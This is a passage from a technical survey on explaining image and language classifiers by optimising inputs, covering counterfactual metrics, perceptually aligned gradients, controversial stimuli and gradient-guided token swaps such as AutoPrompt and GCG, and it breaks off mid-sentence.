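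| Split FID | 27.7 | 20.2 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.4 |

The last three methods come from overlapping teams at the Technical University of Denmark, and the differences between them are small.

FID can be misleading. A method that returned every photograph unchanged would get a perfect FID and perfect face similarity, with a flip rate near zero. Methods that copy most pixels from the original get some of the same advantage. The ACE paper therefore proposed split FID, which compares counterfactuals made from one part of the dataset with real photographs from the other part. MaskDiME's FID is 86% lower than DiME's, but its split FID is only 35% lower, so copied pixels probably explain much of the apparent gain in realism.

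Researchers also often calculate realism and closeness only for the counterfactuals that flip the prediction. When Jeanneret and colleagues reran an older method, DiVE, on CelebA smiles, it flipped only 45% of predictions. More optimisation steps raised this to 92%, but the share of faces that a recognition network matched to the original person fell from 97% to 73%.

Methods that work well on faces may not work well on other images. For ImageNet photographs of zebras and sorrel horses, DiME changed no predictions, and ACE changed 47% or 81%, depending on its distance measure. MaskDiME and CLEAR changed nearly all the predictions.

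### When the generator supplies the visible change

As with the bell pepper, the generator can add details that the classifier ignores. If a smile classifier uses only the corners of the mouth, for example, the generator may also raise the cheeks. The counterfactual can still score well, but someone comparing it with the original would wrongly conclude that the classifier also uses the cheeks.

A measure designed to detect spurious correlations doesn't solve this. Jeanneret and colleagues pointed out that counting changed attributes penalises a method for revealing that a classifier relies on several of them. They proposed the correlation difference:

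CD = Σ_a |c_a − c'_a|

For smiles, c_a is the correlation between smiling and attribute a in the dataset's labels, and c'_a is the correlation between the changes in smiling and the changes in a across the counterfactuals. Lower values are meant to be better.

If smiling and raised cheeks have a correlation of 0.5 in the labels, counterfactuals that reproduce this correlation add nothing to CD, while those whose cheeks change independently of the smile add 0.5. But the target value comes from the labels, so a generator that copies the dataset's correlations gets a good score even if the classifier doesn't use cheeks.

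C-VCE shows how the generator can influence the result. Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to photographs of women, a rare combination in CelebA. L-DVCE flipped the prediction for 75% of the images, although the beards looked pasted on, while C-VCE flipped it for only 1.3%. They present C-VCE's low rate as a strength because the method respects the correlations in its training data. But this makes C-VCE less useful for explaining the classifier, because its images would almost never reveal that the classifier can predict "beard" for altered photographs of women, as L-DVCE's results show.

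When Oueslati and colleagues changed the "male" attribute, C-VCE removed make-up but kept long hair. They attribute this to the training data too, since CelebA includes men with long hair. The removal of make-up is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses make-up to recognise women.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals generally have no known correct answer to check them against. One way to test a suspected cue is to look for it in photographs that no generator has altered.

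### A smile classifier that responds to cheekbones

The ACE researchers noticed in counterfactuals for the CelebA-HQ smile classifier that high cheekbones and red cheeks seemed to push the prediction towards "smiling". To test this, they photographed someone with high cheekbones who wasn't smiling, and the classifier predicted a smile. Red make-up on the cheeks increased the classifier's confidence.

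Other counterfactuals suggested that frowning could change the prediction from "young" to "old". Jeanneret and colleagues photographed one person with and without a frown in the same surroundings, and the prediction changed as expected.

These were real photographs, so the cues can't have come from a generator. The make-up test is better evidence about smiles than the cheekbone test, because it altered one feature of a face. In the cheekbone test, the person's face may have had other features that the classifier associates with smiling. Both tests used individual photographs, so they don't show how often the classifier makes this mistake.

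For FiRe's test on chest X-rays, the researchers chose a cue in advance, a pacemaker. FiRe changed the prediction for every image by editing out the pacemaker. This is good evidence that FiRe can remove a known cue, but the test didn't measure whether someone looking at the counterfactuals would discover the cue without being told about it.

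## How adversarial training changes the optimised input

Maximising a class score without an image prior usually only makes a photograph grainier. When the network is adversarially trained, the same procedure often produces an image that people recognise as the target class. Researchers say such a network has perceptually aligned gradients. The objective and optimiser are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the network's weights. There are several explanations for this difference, and what a recognisable image shows about the network depends on which of them are right.

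### Training on the hardest nearby inputs

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst slightly altered version of each example:

min_θ E[ max_(‖δ‖≤ε) L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ is the set of weights, x an example with label y, L the loss, δ the perturbation and ε its maximum size. E is the average over the training data. The inner maximisation is the familiar loop that changes an input while the weights stay fixed:

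1. Add a small random perturbation to a training image.
2. Change the perturbation by gradient ascent to raise the loss, and pull it back whenever it exceeds ε.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image.
4. Repeat with other images.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial classification task to explain how adversarial training changes a classifier. The label y is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals y in 95% of examples. Another 1,600 features are weak, each with a mean of 0.1·y and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features reduces the standard deviation to 1/40 = 0.025, so the sign of the average matches y more than 99.99% of the time.

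Suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to 0.2. Shifting all the weak features against the label changes each one's mean to −0.1·y, so their average almost always predicts the wrong label. The strong feature is still right 95% of the time, because a change of 0.2 can't reverse its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this setting, the weak features determine nearly every prediction of a standard type of linear classifier after ordinary training, but get no weight after adversarial training. The gradient of a linear classifier's score with respect to the input is its list of weights. Raising the ordinary classifier's score therefore changes all 1,600 weak features slightly, which in an image would look like noise, whereas raising the adversarially trained classifier's score changes only the strong feature.

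### Gradients and large perturbations

The same paper compared standard and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet's animals into nine broad groups. When plotted pixel by pixel, the loss gradients of the standard networks looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features of the object. The plots show the gradients with no processing other than scaling and clipping for display.

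Tsipras and colleagues then changed images by gradient ascent to raise the loss, allowing much larger changes than in training. On Restricted ImageNet, they limited the length of the change to 40, compared with 1 during training. Spread evenly over a 224×224-pixel colour image, a length of 1 changes each value by less than one brightness level, and a length of 40 by about 26 levels. The standard network's images looked like noisy versions of the originals, while the adversarially trained network's images often looked like another animal. Both networks had the same limit, so the size of the change can't explain the difference. The researchers judged the images by eye and describe the experiments as exploratory.

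### Inverting both kinds of network

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, applied inversion to two ResNet-50s, one standard and one adversarially trained with ε = 3. They matched the activations R of the second-to-last layer, with no image prior:

minimise ‖R(x1 + δ) − R(x2)‖

The optimisation starts at x1 and changes it to bring its activations close to those of x2. When x1 was an unrelated photograph, the standard network's result usually still looked like x1, even though its activations nearly matched those of x2. The adversarially trained network's result looked like x2, though not in every detail. When x1 was random noise, only the adversarially trained network gave recognisable reconstructions of x2.

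Adversarial training may make the activations hard to change near each image, which could explain why the optimisation has to move further but not why the image moves towards x2. To test this explanation, Engstrom and colleagues limited the distance from x1. The standard network's activations could match the target after a small change to the image, while the adversarially trained network needed a change much larger than the training limit of 3 for a close match. Visible features of x2 began to appear even when the limit was too tight for a good match.

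The adversarially trained network also gave good reconstructions of images from classes outside its training data and of structured random patterns. Its features are therefore useful for more than the nine groups of animals it learned to classify.

Adversarial training also improved activation maximisation. Maximising one unit in the second-to-last layer produced similar concepts from different starting images, and the same concepts appeared in the test images that activated the unit most. Optimising a photograph could add stripes or red limbs to an animal. Images from a standard VGG16 were harder to interpret, even when Engstrom and colleagues used random shifts and rotations as priors.

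These comparisons again rely on the researchers' own judgement of the images. Feather and colleagues' metamer experiments, which also favoured adversarial training, are stronger evidence because people had to identify the images.

### Recognisable images without adversarial training

Randomised smoothing makes a classifier robust by averaging its outputs over noisy copies of the input:

f_smooth(x) = E[f(x + noise)]

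For example, the sine term in f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(50x) changes the output by at most 0.1, but it makes the slope vary between −4 and 6, so gradient ascent can move in the wrong direction. Averaging f over input noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost removes the sine term, so the slope becomes very close to 1 everywhere.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, smoothed an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained on noisy photographs, without adversarial training. Over 300 steps, they optimised the input to maximise a target class's logit, averaged over 20 noisy copies at each step. The resulting images resembled the target class, but many lacked overall coherence. One image of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes. Using more noise tended to produce a single object, while using less scattered parts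 of the object across the image.

This shows that adversarial training isn't necessary, but it doesn't show that the smoothed network needs no image prior. Maximising the average logit over noisy copies is the same calculation as maximising the original network's logit with random noise as a prior, and random noise is one of the transformations MACO uses. The original network was also trained on noisy photographs, which may have helped. Kaur and colleagues compared it with an adversarially trained version and found little difference in image quality, but they didn't test smoothing on a network trained only on clean photographs.

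The effect of adversarial training also extends beyond classifiers. *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Sandoval-Segura, 2022) used adversarially trained segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, to fill in missing regions plausibly.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* tested larger image–text models on a dataset in which people had chosen which of two distorted image patches was closer to an original. Standard CLIP models averaged 66% to 69% for agreement with people, and adversarially trained versions averaged 73% to 74%. The largest model, ViT-L/14, improved the most. These results support the idea that adversarially trained models have features closer to human perception, but the test measured similarity between given images and did not include optimised ones.

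### Do aligned gradients make a network robust?

The connection might also run in the opposite direction. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any perturbed images. They added a term to the ordinary loss:

λ · Σ_c [1 − cos(∇f_c(x), g_c(x))]

Here ∇f_c(x) is the gradient of the network's output for class c, and g_c(x) is a direction that should make the image look more like that class. The simplest choice for g_c(x) points from the current image to one fixed photograph of the class, or to the average of all its training photographs. A more principled choice uses two estimates from a diffusion model:

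∇log p(c|x) = ∇log p(x|c) − ∇log p(x)

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, both on ordinary images and under attacks with a maximum length of 0.5.

| Training | Ordinary images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one photograph | 79.5% | 46.6% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% |
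| Adversarial | 86.8% | 60.8% |

Increasing λ made the optimised images look more like the target classes and made the network more robust. This is good evidence that training for particular gradients can produce robustness, but weaker evidence that the gradients' resemblance to human perception is responsible, because pointing every gradient for a class towards one arbitrary photograph gave most of the benefit. Such gradients change little between neighbouring images, which may matter more than whether their direction is meaningful to people.

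Aligned gradients don't guarantee robustness either. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) trained networks against very small perturbations. These networks had aligned gradients and were about as accurate as standard networks, but they were not very robust. Sandoval-Segura describes them as having little to no robustness.

The distance formula for a linear classifier shows how this is possible. Suppose two classifiers each have a score gap of 1 and their gradients point in the same direction, with lengths 1 and 10. The decision boundary is 1 away for the first and 0.1 away for the second, but their gradients are equally well aligned because alignment depends only on direction.

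### Changes that leave the natural images

Natural images occupy a small part of the space of all possible images, often pictured as a thin curved sheet called the data manifold. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains alignment by distinguishing changes along this sheet, which lead to other natural images, from changes at right angles to it, which lead away from natural images.

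Suppose images have two pixels that are always equal, so the data manifold is the line x1 = x2. A network that computes 3·x1 − x2 has the gradient (3, −1). It is the sum of (1, 1), which runs along the line, and (2, −2), which is perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part accounts for 80% of the gradient's squared length. A gradient step from (1, 1) therefore makes the pixels unequal and produces an unnatural image.

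The function x1 + x2 gives the same output for every natural image, but its gradient is (1, 1). Training can therefore remove the (2, −2) part without losing accuracy. Reducing the (1, 1) part would also make the network less sensitive, but the network needs that part to tell natural images apart. So even a training method that penalises sensitivity equally in all directions should mainly reduce sensitivity to unnatural changes.

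Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random noise, the share of the gradient that leads off the manifold equals the share of the output's sensitivity that comes from off-manifold noise. In the example, both are 0.8. So being insensitive to off-manifold changes and having gradients that lie along the manifold are two descriptions of the same property. This result does not explain why robust training produces that property, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of that step.

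However, their experiments support it. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including smoothing and a penalty on the gradient's length, and used an autoencoder to estimate which changes stay on the manifold. They measured alignment by comparing the gradients with a diffusion model's estimate of how to make an image more probable. As they strengthened the training, the networks passed through three regimes.

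| Regime | Sensitivity to unnatural changes | Sensitivity to natural changes | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | High | High | Not aligned |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Still high | High | Aligned |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Falls steeply | Less aligned again |

The middle regime is named after the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best classifier possible when the data distribution is known exactly. This classifier does not need to respond to parts of an image that carry no information about the class. In a related test, the researchers added a distracting letter "A" to pictures of digits. The standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger.

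This explanation fits the other evidence better than a rule that robust networks have aligned gradients. It applies to smoothing as well as adversarial training, and it predicts that alignment declines when training makes a network too insensitive. It is also consistent with weak adversarial training producing aligned gradients but little robustness, because alignment depends on the ratio between the two kinds of sensitivity, while robustness also depends on their size. But the estimates of the manifold and the ideal gradient come from other networks, so the measured boundaries between the regimes are approximate.

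*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) shows a limit to the alignment. It compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those in a network's perceptual manifold, which is roughly the set of all inputs that the network assigns to a class. The overlap was about what chance would produce for standard networks, and only slightly higher for the most robust ones.

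This is consistent with the off-manifold explanation. In the two-pixel example, the gradient of x1 + x2 is perfectly aligned, but the function outputs 2 for both the natural image (1, 1) and the unnatural image (5, −3). A network that is insensitive to unnatural changes likewise gives many unnatural inputs the same prediction as a natural one. Gradient ascent from a photograph can therefore produce a recognisable image even when most inputs in the class would be unrecognisable to a person.

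### What a recognisable image is evidence of

Engstrom and colleagues argue that a robust network's images reflect the network alone, because optimising them requires no prior. The images are better evidence about that particular network, but adversarial training has already influenced which features it uses, and the researcher chose the kind and size of perturbation used in training. A recognisable image therefore doesn't show that networks in general learn features like those of human vision.

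An input optimised for an adversarially trained network may not show what a standard network with the same architecture and training data relies on. Engstrom and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 57.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard one. Under attacks of length 3, the adversarially trained network classified 35.2% correctly and the standard one 0.1%. Networks that differ this much probably rely on different features. In the artificial task with 1,600 weak features, an input optimised for the robust classifier would show only the strong feature, which hardly ever decides the standard classifier's predictions.

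The noise from a standard network may also be informative. Sandoval-Segura describes an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images slightly towards another class and gave them that class's label. For instance, an altered picture of a horse still looked like a horse but was labelled "dog". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images still learned to classify ordinary photographs. The faint patterns must therefore carry information about the classes, even though people can't see it. Replacing them with a clear picture from a robust network would hide part of what the standard network uses.

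The same caution applies when researchers use a robust network to explain another model. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses the features of adversarially trained ImageNet networks to define which paths between images count as natural, and cites the off-manifold explanation as a reason. This steers the search away from faint adversarial patterns, so the counterfactuals may omit them even if the classifier being explained relies on them.

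## Inputs on which two models disagree

Two networks can rely on different features and still classify almost every ordinary image the same way. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) therefore optimise images so that two models give conflicting answers. They call these images controversial stimuli, and use people's answers to decide which model is closer to human recognition.

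Accurate models rarely disagree on test images, because at least one of them must be wrong when they do. On the MNIST digits, two of the models in the study have error rates of 0.24% and 0.47%, so they disagree on at most 0.71% of the test images. A random sample of 100 would contain less than one such image on average.

The more accurate of two models isn't necessarily more like human vision. Golan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates pets from wild animals. Owners usually photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A model could therefore be very accurate by detecting traces of the camera, without recognising animals as people do.

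### An objective with two targets

Suppose model A should report class a and model B should report class b. The simplest score for an image x is

c(x) = min{p_A(a|x), p_B(b|x)}

The minimum is low unless both models give their target classes a high probability, whereas the average can be 50% even when the models agree completely. This happens in the pair of small example networks if the target is B for the first network and A for the second. At (3, 3), both networks predict A with a probability of 99.8%, so the average of the two target probabilities is 50% and the minimum is 0.2%. At (2.5, 0.5), the networks disagree and both target probabilities are 73%, so the minimum is also 73%.

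Using the minimum also focuses the search on whichever network is further from its target. At (2, 1), the target probabilities are 27% for the first network and 88% for the second, so the score and its gradient depend only on the first. Making the second network more confident wouldn't raise the score.

The models in the study don't use a softmax, so they can report several classes in one image, or none. An image that contains both a 7 and a 3 could then score highly without any disagreement. The full score prevents this with two more terms:

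c(x) = min{p_A(a|x), 1 − p_A(b|x), p_B(b|x), 1 − p_B(a|x)}

If both models give both digits a probability of 0.9, the simple score is 0.9 and the full score is 0.1.

In practice, the program replaces the probabilities with logits l_i, with the sign reversed for the two classes that should be absent, and maximises a smooth version of the minimum:

−log Σ_i exp(−α·l_i)

The constant α controls how strongly the lowest term dominates. If two terms are 1 and 2, the lower one gets 73% of the weight in the gradient at α = 1 and over 99.99% at α = 10. The program raises α from 1 to 10 and then to 100.

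The search starts from random noise, so any recognisable shape in the result must come from the models. The search can fail, for instance if both models assign the same images to the two classes.

### Why people's answers can decide

Suppose model A classifies an image as a 7 and model B classifies it as a 3. At least one model is wrong by human standards, and both are if people see neither digit. The image is therefore an adversarial example for at least one of the models, but the optimisation doesn't require specifying which.

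People judge a controversial stimulus after the optimisation has finished, so it can be arbitrarily far from any real image. Ordinary adversarial examples, by contrast, rely on the assumption that a small enough change does not change the true class.

### Nine models of handwritten digits

The first experiment compared nine MNIST models. Most were discriminative, trained only to tell the digits apart. Two were generative, which means that they model what images of each digit look like and classify an image by how well it fits each digit's model. One of these, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), uses a separate neural network for each digit. The other, a Gaussian kernel density estimate, measures how close an image's pixels are to those of the training examples.

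Golan and colleagues selected 20 controversial stimuli for each of the 36 pairs of models and added 100 ordinary test images. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in each image, from 0% to 100%. Each model's score is the correlation between its probabilities and a person's ratings, averaged over the 30 people.

| Model | Test error | All images | Controversial | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
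| ABS | 1.00% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Capsule network, classifying by reconstruction | 0.29% | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian kernel density estimate | 3.21% | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Adversarially trained, limited total change | 1.07% | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Small VGG, also trained on non-digits | 0.59% | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.42% | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Capsule network | 0.24% | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
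| Adversarially trained, limited change per pixel | 1.47% | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Small VGG | 0.47% | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

On ordinary digits, four of the nine models have the same score to two decimal places. The controversial stimuli spread the scores out and rank the models very differently. The capsule network has the lowest test error but ranks near the bottom on these stimuli, while ABS ranks first despite doing worse than every discriminative model on ordinary digits.

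When both models in a pair were discriminative, the images usually looked meaningless to people, which counts against both models. Training on non-digits such as letters and scrambled digits didn't prevent this. When one model was generative, people almost always saw a digit, usually the generative model's target.

ABS, unlike the other networks, has one network per digit, but this doesn't seem to explain its lead. Ten small VGG networks, one for each digit, produced images no more recognisable than those of a single VGG. Starting the search from real digits instead of noise didn't change the pattern either.

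No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average ratings of the other participants did.

### Seven models of small photographs

The second experiment used CIFAR-10, with 420 controversial stimuli and 60 ordinary photographs. Golan and colleagues ran it twice, with new stimuli and 30 new people each time, and got nearly identical results. ABS reportedly doesn't scale to photographs, so they used JEM-20, a hybrid model trained both to classify images and to estimate how probable they are.

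| Model | Test error | All images | Controversial | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM-20 | 9.7% | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Adversarially trained, limited change per pixel | 13.0% | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Adversarially trained, limited total change | 18.4% | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| VGG-16, first trained on ImageNet | 4.4% | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Predictive coding network | 6.7% | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
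| Wide ResNet | 6.2% | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian kernel density estimate | 61.2% | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

JEM-20's overall lead over the adversarially trained networks comes mainly from the ordinary photographs, since the difference on controversial stimuli wasn't significant. The comparison with the Wide ResNet is more informative because the two have the same architecture, and JEM-20 scored more than twice as high on the controversial stimuli. But JEM-20 also adjusts each input in 20 steps before classifying it, so its different training may not fully explain the higher score.

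Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may include generative elements. The kernel density estimate came last in their comparison, so being generative isn't enough to bring a model closer to people. The researchers told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category, which may have affected the scores. In pilot tests, some people had rated every unnatural image zero.

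### How different two faces look

Models can also disagree on responses other than class labels. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compares models of how different two faces look to people. It also mentions earlier work that compared language models by the relative probabilities they assign to sentences.

Six networks shared the VGG-16 architecture but differed in their training. One learned to categorise objects, two to identify faces, and two to compress and reconstruct faces. In each pair, one network trained on photographs and the other on synthetic faces from the Basel Face Model, a graphics program that draws a face from lists of numbers for its shape and texture. The sixth network learned inverse rendering, which means recovering those numbers, the pose and the lighting from the picture. A network's prediction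 for two faces was the squared distance between the activations they produced.

The objective treats each model m in turn as if it had produced the human answers:

U = Σ_m p(m) · f(ψ(m, m) − max_(m'≠m) ψ(m, m'))

Here p(m) is the prior probability that m is the best model, and ψ measures how well one model predicts another's answers. For ψ(m, m), the prediction comes from a second copy of m, trained from different random weights. The difference in brackets is m's lead over its closest rival. The function f(x) = −e^(−10x) gives priority to models that the faces don't yet separate. Raising a lead from −0.1 to 0 increases f by 1.72, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 increases f by only 0.23.

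The loop changed the numbers that define the faces, using gradients passed back through the graphics program. For comparison, the researchers made a random set of face pairs and a systematic set, in which the differences between paired faces ranged evenly from none to very large. Each set had 72 pairs and its own 30 participants, who arranged six pairs at a time on a scale from "identical" to "maximally different".

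No network predicted people's judgements of the random or systematic pairs significantly better than all the others. People's judgements of the systematic pairs were highly reliable, but all six networks predicted them almost as well as the data allowed. With the optimised pairs, the inverse-rendering network predicted people's judgements significantly better than the other five did. A second set of optimised pairs gave the same result.

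However, the test favoured the winning network because it had learned to recover the same numbers that the optimisation was changing. Familiarity with synthetic faces can't fully explain the win, since two of the losing networks had also trained on them. The researchers planned to repeat the test with faces from other generators.

### Robust classifiers that conflict with each other

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. Optimising pixels for two robust models often gives unrecognisable images, so they used the generative model BigGAN as a prior. Their objective was to minimise

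−log p_A(a|x) − log p_B(b|x)

This also favours the model further from its target, because raising a probability from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising one from 50% to 100%. The search used an evolutionary algorithm rather than gradients, changing the generator's input and keeping the most promising variants.

Sixty people judged 1,008 images, choosing between the two target classes, and each image received ten judgements. The four classifiers each matched between 48.6% and 51.3% of the answers. Their average had to be 50%, because every answer matches exactly one of the two models that an image targets, but no classifier did much better than the others. A model close to human vision could have matched over 85%, which is how often the majority of the other participants predicted a person's choice.

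The same classifiers matched 65% to 72% of participants' answers on images made for other pairs. Much of the mismatch is therefore specific to the targeted model, as with model metamers. Another 17 robust classifiers matched 67% of answers on average, compared with 81% agreement between two participants. Accuracy under attack didn't predict which of the 17 agreed more with people. Adversarial training constrains a network only near its training images, and these stimuli lie outside that region.

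### Finding the difference with a diffusion model

Controversial stimuli test which model is more like people. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, instead look for a visible description of how two classifiers differ. They maximise the difference in the probability that classifiers f and g give one class y:

p_f(y|x) − p_g(y|x)

Stable Diffusion generates the image x. The loop starts with the prompt "a photograph of" followed by the class name, then changes the starting noise and the encoded prompt using gradients passed back through all 25 denoising steps. Unlike the objective with two target classes, this objective doesn't specify which class g should predict instead of y.

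The first comparison was between an adversarially trained (robust) vision transformer and a standard one. When the image was optimised to raise the robust network's confidence and lower the standard network's, the objects kept their shapes but their surfaces became smooth, like a cartoon. The opposite objective, from the same starting image, changed the shapes considerably and added texture, so the starting image alone doesn't explain why the shapes survived in the first case. These results support the view that robust networks rely more on shape.

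Augustin and colleagues also compared a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet with zero-shot CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with the text of each class name. CLIP chose class names that only partly matched the image, labelling waffles "waffle iron", stone bridges "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". It also gave the label "space bar" to an image of those words in front of a starry background. The same errors appeared when a vision transformer replaced the ConvNeXt, so they probably come from CLIP.

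In a third comparison, a ConvNeXt labelled empty wine glasses "goblet", while a vision transformer labelled them "red wine". Augustin and colleagues count both labels as wrong, so the objective can reveal a difference between two models even when neither is right.

### Rare and common disagreements

Even if two models disagreed on only one photograph in a million, optimisation could produce a thousand images on which they disagree. In the face study, Golan and colleagues liken controversial stimuli to a magnifying glass, and they use the scores to compare models rather than as an absolute measure of how well each one predicts people's responses.

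Measuring how often a disagreement occurs requires ordinary data. Augustin and colleagues searched a large collection of web images for cases like those they had generated. They found many that confirmed the errors with bridges and spoons, but only a few like the "space bar" image. They also found that CLIP labelled 14% of the viaducts in the ImageNet validation set "steel arch bridge". That is about seven of the 50 viaduct images, which is a serious fault for that class, but it has almost no effect on overall accuracy because the full set contains 50,000 images.

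## Optimising text for language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and computes everything else from these embeddings. A neuron, a direction, an SAE latent or a next-token logit therefore has a gradient with respect to the embeddings, just as a unit in an image network has a gradient with respect to the pixels.

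The gradient is harder to use for text than for images, however. A pixel value can rise from 0.50 to 0.51, but a prompt can't contain a token that is 99% "cat" and 1% "dog". Token embeddings are separate points, and a gradient step from one of them almost always ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any token.

### Why gradient steps fail on text

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with the embeddings (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, −1). The prompt contains the first token, and the gradient of the objective is (1, −2). A step of size 0.1 leads to (0.1, 0.8), which isn't any token's embedding. Replacing this point with the nearest embedding returns the search to (0, 1), where it started.

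The program could instead take many steps and convert the result to tokens only at the end. But the objective may then be high at a point that no text can produce, and much lower at the nearest token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, cite an earlier attempt on BERT where this happened. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) attributes this problem to the mismatch with discrete tokens and to polysemanticity, the tendency of one neuron or direction to respond to several unrelated things.

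A third option is to optimise a weighted mixture of tokens and gradually push the weight onto one of them. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* does this by penalising the entropy of the weights, which is high when many tokens share the weight and zero when one token has all of it. It optimises a label for a feature rather than an input that activates it. A second language model uses the label to predict when the feature is active. In early tests, the method found sensible one-token labels for features that detect animals, mammals, Chinese text and numbers. Thompson and colleagues report that optimising inputs as mixtures of tokens had moderate success on small models but failed on BERT.

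### Estimating the effect of a swap

Most recent methods keep real tokens in the prompt at all times and use the gradient only to guess which swaps are worth trying. Let e be the embedding of the current token, e' the embedding of a possible replacement, and f the objective with the rest of the prompt fixed. For a small change, the gradient gives

f(e') ≈ f(e) + (e' − e) · ∇f(e)

so the estimated gain from the swap is (e' − e) · ∇f(e), the new embedding minus the old one, times the gradient.

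The formula treats the objective as if it kept changing at the same rate all the way to the new token. In the example, suppose the true objective is f(x, y) = x − y², whose gradient at (0, 1) is (1, −2).

| Replacement | Change in the embedding | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | (0, −2) | 4 | 0 |

The second swap looks four times as good but leaves the objective unchanged. The objective rises until y reaches 0, then falls by the same amount on the way to −1. The program therefore has to run the model on the promising candidates and compute the objective exactly, which shows that (1, 1) is the better choice.

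*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the estimate to find small edits that mislead text classifiers. It represents each character as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the character in use and a 0 for every other character. The gradient then has one entry per possible character, and the estimated gain from replacing character a with character b is the entry for b minus the entry for a. In one example, changing a single letter in "mood" switched a news classifier's prediction from "world" with 57% confidence to "science and technology" with 95%.

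One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the gain from every token swap at every position. For a prompt of 12 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, computing these gains exactly would take about 600,000 forward passes.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) applied the estimate to whole tokens but left out the subtraction, scoring each candidate by its embedding times the gradient. In the example, the scores become −1 and 2 instead of 1 and 4, but the ranking is the same because the omitted term depends only on the current token. The method then ran the model on the highest-scoring candidates and kept the best.

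The aim was to find out what BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, had learned before any training on a specific task. The objective was the probability that the model filled a blank with a word for the correct label. With a handwritten prompt, RoBERTa correctly classified 85.2% of film reviews as positive or negative. With the optimised words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank, it classified 91.4% correctly. For BERT, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 82.3%.

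A model that does badly with a handwritten prompt may therefore have learned more than that prompt reveals. Some of the gain could also come from the labelled reviews that guided the search. The words the search found make no sense to people, so they are evidence of what the model can do but not of how it does it.

Later work mostly takes its swap step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023:

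1. Start from a random prompt.
2. Use the gradient to score every token in the vocabulary at every position.
3. Choose a position at random, and draw replacements at random from the tokens with the best scores.
4. Run the model on each altered prompt and keep the best one.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Prompts that GCG optimises for activation alone are usually gibberish, with fragments of words, languages and punctuation mixed together. Thompson and colleagues developed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) to find prompts that activate a feature and are also fluent. They maximised

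f(t) − (λ/n) · Σ −log p(t_(i+1) | t_1, …, t_i)

Here f(t) is the activation for prompt t, n is the number of tokens in the prompt, and p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The average of −log p is the prompt's cross-entropy, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Passages of 12 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, have an average cross-entropy of about 3.7. The model would get the same value, log 40, if it gave every token in a passage a probability of 1 in 40. The standard deviation is 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treat prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 as reasonably ordinary text.

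Two of their prompts for the same neuron illustrate the effect of λ.

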